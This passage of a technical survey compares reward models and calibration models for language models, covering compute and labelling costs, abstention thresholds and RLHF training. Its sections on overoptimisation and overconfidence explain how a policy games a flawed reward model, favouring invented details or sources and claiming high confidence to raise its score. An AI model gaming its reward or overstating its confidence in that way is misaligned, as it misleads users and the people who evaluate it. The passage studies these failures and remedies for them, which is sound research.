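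With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. If $p$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.09 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.01 for an estimate of 0.3. Training therefore pushes this output down until only about 10% of the true probabilities lie below it. A developer can use the output as a lower bound when an overestimate would be harmful.

With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, which, as shown earlier, pushes a model towards false certainty when the target is a single outcome. A single outcome is 0 or 1, so the median outcome is also 0 or 1. Here the target is the share of successful completions, which can also fall between 0 and 1, so its median is a sensible estimate, though not necessarily a calibrated one. Suppose the reward model cannot distinguish three equally common openings whose chances of success are 0, 0 and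 0.9. The median is 0, while a calibrated estimate would be the mean, 0.3. The ECE figures in the table use the median, which may account for some of the remaining error.

The correction lowered the ECE in all 12 cases. Some of the AIME results are easy to match, though, because Llama 3.2 1B solves almost none of the problems and a constant output of zero would do as well. The correction's transfer from MATH questions to AIME is more impressive, since the language models succeed far more often on MATH. The new layer must have learned to recognise signs of difficulty.

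Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin) generally did worse on AIME. If the openings of answers to an easy and a hard question both score 0.9, these methods correct both to the same value. They worked better for a weak model such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose chances of success the reward model overestimated nearly everywhere.

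Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that weights every bin equally, and it rose in two of the 12 cases. On MATH500, however, its values before correction match the ordinary ECE to four decimal places for all six language models. Two different measures are unlikely to agree so closely, so the MATH500 comparison may contain a copying error.

#### Separating two causes of error

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error in a process reward into two parts. Write $q_1$ for the chance of success with the policy that produced the training labels, and $q_2$ for the chance with the policy now in use. Then

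$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

When a reward score is read as a probability of success after the policy has changed, part of the error comes from the reward model itself and the rest from the change of policy. If the score is 0.85, and the old policy succeeds 80% of the time and the new one 30%, the total error is 0.55, with 0.05 from the reward model and 0.50 from the change. More training data of the same kind could remove only the 0.05.

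Qiao and colleagues tested each part on mathematics problems with images. With the original policy, errors on familiar kinds of problem centred on zero, while errors on a geometry dataset left out of training were much larger. They then switched to a weak policy with 2 billion parameters and had it complete each opening 16 times. The scores were too high on average for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones. With 16 completions, chance typically moves an observed rate near 0.5 by about 0.125, but upward as often as downward, so it cannot explain the consistent overestimates.

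The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, combines several reward models. A separate network learns how much weight to give each model for a given opening, based on how well its predictions fit the observed completions. Suppose 12 of 16 completions succeed, and one reward model predicted a success probability of 0.75 while another predicted 0.50. The result is about eight times as likely under the first prediction, so if the two models start with equal weights, the first ends up with 89%.

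BayesianPRM then shifts the weights towards the lower predictions by multiplying each model's weight by $e^{-r/t}$, where $r$ is the model's prediction and $t$ is a constant. If two equally weighted models predict 0.9 and 0.5 and $t = 0.2$, their weights become 12% and 88%, and the combined estimate drops from 0.70 to 0.55. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate estimates on several benchmarks of reasoning about images.

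The size of this reduction depends on how much the reward models disagree, which may be only weakly related to how weak the new policy is. If every model learned from a strong policy and predicts 0.9, the combined estimate is still 0.9, even if the policy in use succeeds only 30% of the time. Park and colleagues' correction can detect that difference because it is fitted to completions from the policy in use, but a developer has to repeat it for each new policy.

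## What each model costs to train and run

A developer needs labels, computing power to train a model, and more computing power every time the model scores an answer, so the number of trainable parameters is only part of what a method requires. Papers on calibration often describe their methods as lightweight. Liu and colleagues call LitCab lightweight because it trains a single layer with less than 2% as many parameters as the language model. The graph network of Li and colleagues is smaller than nearly any reward model, but scoring an answer with it takes more computation than with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

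### Counting operations

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6. After the forward pass, the software works backwards through the network and calculates how the loss would change with each layer's inputs and with each of its weights. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. For a network with $N$ parameters and a text of $T$ tokens,

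$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NT, \qquad C_{\text{training}} \approx 6NT.$$

Scoring an 80-token prompt with a 20-token answer takes about 0.08 trillion operations with an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters and about 1.6 trillion with a decoder of 8 billion.

The rule overestimates because it counts parameters that aren't used in any arithmetic. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B has no language-modelling head, and it only looks up its input embeddings in a table. The head and the embeddings each account for about 525 million of the base model's 8 billion parameters, so the true figure is nearer 1.4 trillion.

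The rule also leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, this adds less than 1% at 100 tokens but about a quarter at 16,000, the maximum length in Skywork-Reward-V2. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ should count only the parameters in use. Two methods with the same number of operations can also take very different amounts of time.

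### The cost of scoring one answer

The table gives the approximate extra work each method needs to score the 20-token answer after an 8-billion-parameter language model has written it.

| Method | Parameters of the scoring model | Extra operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, likelihood known | 2 | almost 0 |
| Linear probe, hidden state known | 4,097 | almost 0 |
| LitCab layer | 131 million | 0.005 |
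| DeBERTa encoder | 0.4 billion | 0.08 |
| Decoder reward model | 8 billion | 1.6 |
| Graph network with 30 sampled answers | 0.66 million | 9.6 |

The first three methods take little compute because they reuse numbers that the language model computed while writing. Given the likelihood, Platt scaling takes one multiplication, one addition and a sigmoid. It can't be applied if a company's interface hides the token probabilities, because the likelihood is then unavailable. If the answer comes from a file of old responses, the language model has to process the text again, which takes the same 1.6 trillion operations as the reward model.

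The encoder row covers both APRICOT and OpenAssistant's early reward model, which take the same amount of compute to run. Some of APRICOT's optional inputs increase the compute it needs. If the language model writes 100 tokens of reasoning only for the encoder to read, writing them adds 1.6 trillion operations and processing the longer input adds another 0.08 trillion, which brings the total to 22 times that of the encoder alone.

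The graph network itself is tiny. Its layer sizes imply about 660,000 parameters and some 40 million operations per graph. Nearly all the cost comes from the sampled answers:

$$30 \times 20 \times 2 \times 8\ \text{billion} = 9.6\ \text{trillion}.$$

This is six times the compute of the reward model's single pass and 120 times the encoder's. The figure assumes that the language model processes the 80-token prompt once and reuses the result. If the software repeats that step for every answer, the total is 48 trillion.

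Sampling fewer answers would reduce the computation. Li and colleagues varied the number of answers from 10 to 50 and found that results improved only slightly with more answers, then levelled off. Ten answers would take 3.2 trillion operations, still twice as many as the reward model. Some reward models need more computation, though. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads the 100 tokens and writes a 500-token assessment also needs 9.6 trillion operations.

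#### Operations and seconds

An Nvidia A100 GPU has a peak speed of about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 9.6 trillion operations should take 0.03 seconds. Li and colleagues report about 2 seconds per question on A100s, based on runs in which 6,000 questions took up to four hours.

Generation is slow because the language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read all 16 GB of weights from memory. At roughly 2 TB per second, each read takes 8 milliseconds, so generating thirty 20-token answers one after another would take at least 4.8 seconds. If the GPU generates all 30 answers in parallel, each read produces 30 tokens and the minimum falls to 0.16 seconds. Li and colleagues also note that parallel sampling would shorten the time.

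A reward model processes all 100 tokens at once, so it reads its weights only once and can finish in about a hundredth of a second. The reported sampling time is 2 seconds, about 200 times as long, although sampling uses only six times as many operations. For a chatbot that has to answer immediately, this delay may matter more than the cost of electricity.

### Training compute

Ulmer and colleagues trained APRICOT on about 12,000 questions and answers. At 100 tokens each, one pass over them takes $12{,}000 \times 100 \times 6 \times 0.4$ billion operations, or about 2.9 quadrillion. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about 23 seconds.

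*RewardUQ* used 62,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback to train reward models. Each pair contains two texts, so one pass with an 8-billion-parameter backbone takes 595 quadrillion operations, or about 80 minutes on the same GPU. Real preference data would take longer because responses to open-ended prompts often run to hundreds of tokens, and *RewardUQ* kept texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

The reward model needs about 200 times as much computation as the encoder, because its backbone is 20 times as large and it processes 10 times as many texts. The choice of loss makes little difference, since the pairwise loss and the squared error both add only a few operations after the network produces its scores. An encoder reward model trained on 6,000 pairs would take the same amount of computation as APRICOT.

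Most calibration methods also need compute to generate the answers they are trained on. An 8-billion-parameter language model needs 19 quadrillion operations to answer 12,000 questions, almost seven times as many as one training pass of the encoder. The gap is much wider for the graph network. Sampling answers to its 4,000 training questions takes a little over two hours at 2 seconds per question. One training pass over the 4,000 graphs takes about half a trillion operations, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter reward model needs to score a single answer.

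Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory and computation needed to fine-tune a large backbone by freezing it and training small matrices added to its layers. It saves a lot of memory but less computation, which falls from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 4. The software no longer calculates gradients for the backbone's own weights, but it still has to pass gradients back through the backbone's layers to reach the added matrices.

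### What the labels cost

Human labels usually cost far more than computation. Prices per comparison vary widely, but if a labeller costs $20 an hour and takes three minutes to read and compare two responses, each comparison costs $1. At that price, the 65,000 human comparisons behind OpenAI's 2020 summarisation models would cost $65,000. The 80 minutes of GPU time in the training example would cost a few dollars.

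Labels from language models are much cheaper than human labels. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 12,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens, at $20, or about a sixth of a cent each. At that rate, 62,000 comparisons would cost about $100. GPT-3.5 is old and current judges are priced differently, but the difference from human labels is large enough to explain why preference datasets have grown so much. *RewardUQ* also used a dataset of 273,000 pairs, and the Skywork backbones it tested had already been trained on 26 million pairs, most of which no human had checked individually.

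Calibration models can be trained adequately on far fewer questions. Li and colleagues trained the graph network and APRICOT on different numbers of TriviaQA questions answered by Llama 3 8B, and the table compares the two.

| Training questions | Graph: ECE | Graph: AUROC | Graph: Brier | APRICOT: ECE | APRICOT: AUROC | APRICOT: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.812 | 0.201 | 0.165 | 0.611 | 0.229 |
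| 300 | 0.062 | 0.836 | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.634 | 0.211 |
| 500 | 0.059 | 0.842 | 0.181 | 0.112 | 0.695 | 0.204 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.853 | 0.177 | 0.105 | 0.722 | 0.192 |
| 4,000 | 0.029 | 0.860 | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.743 | 0.187 |

Trained on 100 questions, the graph network had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than APRICOT trained on 4,000, though its Brier score was slightly worse. Training the graph network on 4,000 questions instead of 100 mainly improved its calibration, cutting its ECE by almost two-thirds but raising its AUROC by only 0.048. APRICOT has to learn from text which kinds of question the language model gets wrong, and 100 questions cover very few kinds.

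The graph network's loss uses a right-or-wrong label for each of the 30 answers to a question, so 100 questions require 3,000 labels and 4,000 questions require 120,000, which is more than many preference datasets contain. The labels were cheap only because a program could assign them.

#### When correctness is cheap to check

Correctness labels cost almost nothing for sums, trivia with a reference answer, or code with unit tests. They also cost little to replace when a developer upgrades the language model and must retrain a calibration model such as APRICOT.

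Long factual texts are harder to label than short answers, since a biography can contain twenty true claims and three false ones. To label such texts for LitCab, Liu and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 to extract each claim and find the part of the text it came from, so that LitCab could compute the claim's confidence from the right tokens. A search model then retrieved relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and GPT-4 decided whether they supported it. A biography with 23 claims therefore needs 23 searches and 23 verdicts, while a trivia answer needs one comparison. The method also depends on Wikipedia covering the subject. Liu and colleagues chose people and topics with Wikipedia pages, but a developer can't choose what users ask about.

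When an encyclopedia doesn't have the evidence needed to check an answer, an expert may have to check it, and a correctness label may then cost more than a preference label. For example, judging whether a diagnosis is right can take longer than judging which of two explanations is clearer.

For much open-ended writing, developers can hardly get correctness labels, however much they pay. Nobody can say whether a poem or a wedding speech is correct, although people can say which of two they prefer. A developer could train a model to predict the share of readers who would like a poem and calibrate its probabilities, but these would be probabilities of approval, and the labels would still have to come from readers.

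### Memory during reinforcement learning

Training a model takes much more memory than using it to produce scores. A common training setup stores 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each weight. An 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore needs about 128 GB to train in full, more than one 80 GB A100 can hold, but only 16 GB to run.

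During RLHF, the finished reward model shares the hardware with several other networks. The table assumes that each has 8 billion parameters.

| Network | Training during RLHF? | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 128 |
| Value function | Yes | 128 |
| Reference copy of the policy | No | 16 |
| Reward model | No | 16 |

The reward model takes up 16 of the 288 GB, or about 6%. GRPO has no value function, so the share rises to 10%. These totals leave out the memory for intermediate results, which depends on the length and number of responses. A 0.4-billion-parameter encoder would need 0.8 GB, while a 235-billion-parameter judge like the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* would need 470 GB, more than all the other networks together.

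For each 100-token prompt and response, the policy, the reference copy and the reward model each take 1.6 trillion operations for a forward pass. One training step on the policy takes another 4.8 trillion. Without a value function, the reward model accounts for a sixth of the total computation. Its share of the time is often smaller, because the policy has to generate its responses one token at a time.

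### Reward heads on frozen backbones

Reward models can also take little compute to train if the developer freezes the language model backbone and trains only a small head. The backbone processes each prompt and response once, and the developer stores the final hidden state as an embedding. Training then uses only these embeddings. With a linear head, training is the logistic regression on differences described earlier, which an ordinary laptop can fit.

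Sun and colleagues tested two slightly larger heads on embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B. One is a three-layer network with 256 hidden units and about 590,000 parameters, fewer than the graph network has. The other is LightGBM, the decision-tree method. The table gives the time to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000, on either a CPU or a V100, an older Nvidia GPU.

| Reward model | CPU | V100 GPU |
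|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | not reported |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2 | over 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Gemma 2B with LoRA | not reported | 79 minutes |

The times for the small heads don't include computing the embeddings. Based on the operation counts above, embedding all 14,000 samples with Gemma 2B would take more than half as much computation as one round of LoRA training and evaluation on them. The saving for a single reward model is therefore much smaller than the difference between the times in the table.

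The advantage grows when researchers reuse the embeddings. Sun and colleagues compared the pairwise loss with a classifier in more than 12,000 runs, which would take about four days at 28 seconds each, but almost two years on one GPU at 79 minutes each.

Embeddings can also require no extra computation in everyday use, because a language model computes hidden states while it writes. A head that takes them as input adds about a million operations per answer. This works only if the same model writes the answer and supplies the embedding. In the experiments, Gemma 2B also embedded answers that Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B had written, which takes an extra forward pass. In reinforcement learning, the policy's hidden states change as it trains, so a head fitted to the old ones could become unreliable. A head trained on the frozen reference copy's hidden states would avoid this problem and need almost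 no extra memory or computation, because that copy already has to process every response to compute the penalty for drift.

The small heads lose some accuracy. To measure this, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models to label 500 to 10,000 pairs, with error rates from about 5% to 45%. The heads beat the GPT-2 reward model in every setting. They matched or beat Gemma 2B with LoRA when labels were scarce or very noisy, and performed about as well in every setting on the harmlessness data. On the helpfulness data, Gemma 2B with LoRA was better overall and improved more with additional and cleaner labels. A head on a frozen backbone can only use existing features, while training the backbone lets the network form new ones if the data is good.

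#### How much the backbone matters

The quality of those features depends heavily on what the backbone was trained for. *RewardUQ* compared small heads on two kinds of frozen backbone, the general-purpose Qwen3 models and the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3. It also tested two methods that train the backbone, one with eight sets of LoRA matrices and the other with DPO. The main measure was a ranking score that rises when a model ranks a pair correctly with high confidence and falls when it ranks a pair incorrectly with high confidence.

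On the general-purpose backbones, the small heads did worse than both methods that train the backbone, but their accuracy and ranking scores improved significantly on the Skywork backbones. There, a single linear head with an uncertainty estimate did best in most settings, although an ensemble of 20 small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The methods that train the backbone depended less on the initial backbone because they could adapt its features.

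The small heads also need much less computation to estimate uncertainty. All 20 networks can read the same hidden state, so an 8-billion-parameter backbone runs once and the total stays close to 1.6 trillion operations. Each set of LoRA matrices changes the hidden states inside the backbone, so eight sets need eight passes, or 12.8 trillion operations. Even with four GPUs and 378 GB of memory, *RewardUQ* tested the LoRA and DPO methods only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters, but it tested the small heads on backbones of up to 32 billion.

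A linear head on a Skywork backbone takes little computation to train because Skywork has already trained the backbone. At 100 tokens per text, one pass over Skywork's 26 million pairs with an 8-billion-parameter backbone takes about 420 times as much computation as the UltraFeedback example, or roughly 23 days on one A100 at the same speed. Skywork has released its models, so other developers can skip this training. But the features come from Skywork's preference data, and a developer whose labellers value something different may still have to train the backbone.

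## What happens when the scores are used to select, abstain or train

To pick the best of several answers to one prompt, a scoring model only has to rank them correctly. Deciding whether to show an answer at all also requires scores that mean the same thing on every prompt. Training is the hardest use, because the policy learns to write whatever scores highest, including answers that the scoring model overrates.

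### Choosing among answers to one prompt

In best-of-N, a developer samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither a reward model's arbitrary offsets between prompts nor Platt scaling of a calibration model's scores affects which answer is kept, because both preserve the order of answers to the same prompt.

Selecting by the two models' scores can still give different answers. In the Suez Canal example, the reward model scores the full sentence with the wrong date higher, while the calibration model scores "1869" higher. The calibration model is the better guide for trivia, but only the reward model is useful for a wedding speech, which has no correctness labels.

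Some calibration models produce good probabilities but can't pick the best of several answers to the same question. If the training target depends only on the question, as it nearly does in APRICOT, the model may learn to give ten different answers to a question the same probability. Best-of-N would then pick at random, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. An AUROC computed over many questions may not reveal this problem, since a model can score well by recognising which questions are easy. A developer who plans to use a calibration model for best-of-N should compute AUROC among answers to the same question.

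In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to state its confidence as a probability after each answer, then used that probability to choose among its answers on seven datasets. Picking the answer with the highest stated confidence worked less well than taking a vote weighted by confidence. The weighted vote also beat an ordinary majority vote and two methods based on likelihood. They didn't include a trained reward model, so the results don't show whether a reward model or a calibration model chooses better. A clean comparison would use both kinds of model, built on the same backbone, to score the same sampled answers.

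Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose three sampled answers give 1869, with a score of 0.2 each, and one gives 1859, with a score of 1.0. The totals are 0.6 and 1.0, so 1859 wins. Adding 1 to every score changes the totals to 3.6 and 2.0, so 1869 wins. A reward model's offset is arbitrary, so the result of the vote would be arbitrary too. Probabilities have a fixed zero, which makes them a more natural choice for weighting votes.

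### Abstaining and passing questions on

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company \$10 on average, and having a member of staff answer instead costs \$2. If the language model's answer is right with probability $p$, showing it costs $10(1-p)$ on average. That is less than \$2 when $p$ is above 0.8. With a cost of $w$ for a wrong answer and $a$ for abstaining, the rule is to answer when

$$p > 1 - \frac{a}{w}.$$

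The rule works only if the model's probability is close to the true one. If a model assigns 0.9 to 100 answers of which 60 are right, the company shows them all and loses \$400, when passing them to staff would have cost \$200. Underconfidence is also expensive. If the model assigns 0.7 to 100 answers of which 95 are right, the company spends \$200 on staff to avoid \$50 worth of errors.

Calibration alone isn't enough either. Suppose half of 100 answers have a 95% chance of being right and the other half 65%. A model that assigns 0.8 to all of them is calibrated, but the expected cost is \$200 whether the company shows them all or passes them all on. With a model that separates the two groups, the company can show the first 50 at an expected cost of \$25 and pass on the rest for \$100, a total of \$125.

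A reward model's raw scores don't fit this rule, because their offsets vary between prompts. A developer can use labelled questions to look for a workable cut-off instead of calculating one from costs. The scores then don't have to be probabilities, but they still have to rank answers to different questions usefully, which the pairwise loss does not require.

If the alternative is a stronger language model, the threshold also depends on how good that model is. Suppose it is right with probability $s$ and costs $k$ per question. Keeping the first model's answer is cheaper when

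$$p > s - \frac{k}{w}.$$

If $s = 0.95$, $k$ is 50 cents and an error still costs \$10, the threshold is 0.90. On a question so hard that the stronger model has only a 60% chance of being right, the threshold falls to 0.55. A single threshold for all questions is therefore an approximation, even when the first model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### How a policy exploits its reward model

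Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's reward score keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the pattern in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimisation the large model's score fell while the smaller model's kept rising.

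A rare error is enough to cause this. Suppose one in every 1,000 responses contains an impressive but invented detail, and the reward model scores these responses 5 points above the rest. On a benchmark of typical responses, the flaw would affect about 0.2% of pairs. In best-of-16, a response with an invented detail would be selected about 1.6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can do far more damage, because the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the flawed responses that the reward model overrates rise from 0.1% to 13% of the policy's output. With $\beta = 0.5$, they reach 96%.

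### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better policy. Accuracy measures only whether responses are ranked in the right order, not how far apart their scores are. If an accurate reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from.

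The effect is easiest to follow in a policy that has a separate logit for each possible response. The gradient of the expected reward for response $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the response's logit, $\pi_i$ its probability and $\bar r$ the average score. If all the scores are close to the average, every gradient is small. Here is an invented example with four responses.

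| Response | True quality | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.2 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs of responses correctly. The inaccurate one ranks the best response first but reverses the order of the other three, so it gets only half the pairs right. Yet if the policy starts with all four responses equally likely, true quality initially rises 12 times as fast under the inaccurate model.

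Razin and colleagues call the spread of the scores reward variance. They show that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to ordinary language models, but it is only a lower bound, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

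A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower, by any factor, than training with one whose accuracy is at most $2/M$, where $M$ is the number of possible responses. This happens when the accurate model's scores are close enough together. The theorem applies to policies with one logit per response. A reward model has accuracy $2/M$ if it ranks one response correctly against all the others and gets every other pair wrong.

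Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 30 would solve the problem in the example, but one multiplier can't fix a model that separates responses well on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical responses and give another's almost identical scores. A single benchmark result therefore can't identify the best reward model for training each policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got better policies from reward models in the policy's own line of checkpoints.

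Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some cases, a policy did better when trained on a learned reward model than on the true reward, because the learned scores were further apart. Accuracy still affects where training ends up. High variance in the scores makes the policy change quickly, so if the reward model is wrong about which responses are best, the policy reaches the bad ones sooner.

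### Would a calibration model fail in the same way?

Calibration would not protect a model from overoptimisation, because it describes an average over the answers the model was tested on. Suppose a calibration model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 0.99, and 99 are right but one cites a source that doesn't exist. The model is perfectly calibrated on this group, yet the policy receives as much reward for the answer with the invented source as for a correct one.

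The danger is greatest on hard questions, where correct answers are rare. Suppose the calibration model gives ordinary wrong answers to a hard question a score of 0.10, but gives 0.99 to the one answer in 1,000 that cites an invented source. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy would cite invented sources in 88% of its answers, and each of those answers would still score 0.99.

One advantage of a calibration model is that its output can't exceed 1. In this example, raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would keep the invented sources below 1% of answers. No fixed $\beta$ gives the same protection with a reward model, because its scores have no upper limit. But the limit also weakens the training signal. A model that scores every answer to an easy question 0.98 or 0.99 produces very little reward variance, and a model trained on question-level targets may give the policy no signal.

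The probabilities can be poorly calibrated even when no policy is being trained to raise them. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether a language model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on the kind of question it was trained on and averaged 0.24 on six other datasets. A program that checks answers against a reference avoids the errors of a learned scorer, but the reward built on it can still have other weaknesses.

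### Why RLHF makes models overconfident

A policy can pick up its reward model's bias, and stated confidence is one example. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked four models to answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two had only supervised fine-tuning, and the other two were the same models after preference training. The models with only supervised fine-tuning used a range of ratings, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high ones.

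Leng and colleagues made two copies of responses in RewardBench and added a made-up confidence rating to each, 7 to 10 on one copy and 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently gave the copy with the high rating a higher score, even for responses that the benchmark lists as worse. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, the models scored the worse one higher much more often than without the ratings.

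A policy trained on such scores can raise its reward by claiming to be sure, even if its answer doesn't improve. Stated confidence can still be useful. Damani and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues' 2023 finding that RLHF models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities.

#### Two remedies

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M changes the reward model. It takes existing preference pairs, adds a high and a low confidence rating to copies of both responses, and trains the reward model further with

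$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r_w^{\text{high}} - r_w^{\text{low}}\big) - \log\sigma\big(r_l^{\text{low}} - r_l^{\text{high}}\big).$$

The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher when it expresses high confidence, and the second trains it to score the rejected response higher when it expresses low confidence. The loss never compares the two responses with each other, so it can only adjust a reward model that already ranks responses. It also needs no correctness labels, which is convenient but makes the training signal imprecise. If both responses are correct and one is better written, the loss still trains the reward model to favor low confidence on the other.

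PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the response as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of earlier scores. If the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is $s$, the policy receives

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.6 receives a reward of 2.08 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.24 with a confidence of 0.2. A response that scores 0.4 receives −0.08 with a confidence of 0.9 and 0.76 with a confidence of 0.2, so expressing doubt about a weak answer raises the reward.

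However, PPO-C does not reward stating the true probability. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the expected reward is highest when $s$ is 1 if the expected score is above average and 0 otherwise, as with the absolute error discussed earlier. The formula also compares responses to all prompts with one running average, although their scores have different offsets, so a correct answer to a question with low scores would get a higher reward if its stated confidence were low.

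The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. In the third row, some training prompts asked for a confidence rating, but the reward model was the ordinary one.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.8 | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
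| PPO | 76.4 | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5 | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 77.1 | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0 | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward model's bias matters. When training rewarded confidence statements with ordinary scores, ECE rose and AUROC fell towards chance, as we would expect if the policy learned to claim high confidence everywhere. Plain PPO had a lower ECE than supervised fine-tuning on both datasets, partly because its accuracy rose.

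PPO-M and PPO-C lowered ECE but barely improved AUROC, and PPO-C's AUROC fell below chance on TruthfulQA. They seem to have lowered the model's confidence overall without making that confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Neither did much harm to scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87, compared with 7.34 before reinforcement learning.

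### Rewarding an honest probability

If a program can check the answer, the reward can include a proper scoring rule. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The policy reasons about the question, gives an answer, considers how sure it is and states a probability $q$. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

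$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the Brier score, whose expected value, as shown earlier, is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$ for an answer that is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the policy maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of $q = p$, which gives $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the policy should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. At $p = 0.7$, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0.

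A reward for correctness alone gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions with each of the two rewards and tested the resulting models on HotpotQA and six other datasets. They also trained a classifier and a linear probe on the correctness-only model's answers, so the table compares separate calibration models with a policy that estimates its own confidence.

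| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Same, with probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

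RLCR lost about a point of accuracy on HotpotQA but had the lowest ECE in both tests. Unlike the classifier, it doesn't need a second 7-billion-parameter model. Its advantage was less clear on mathematics, where the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 to RLCR's 0.67 and both had an ECE of 0.10.

Reasoning about uncertainty made RLCR's responses longer on HotpotQA, at 249 tokens compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this reasoning, it used 113 tokens and its ECE rose to 0.09, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

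### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

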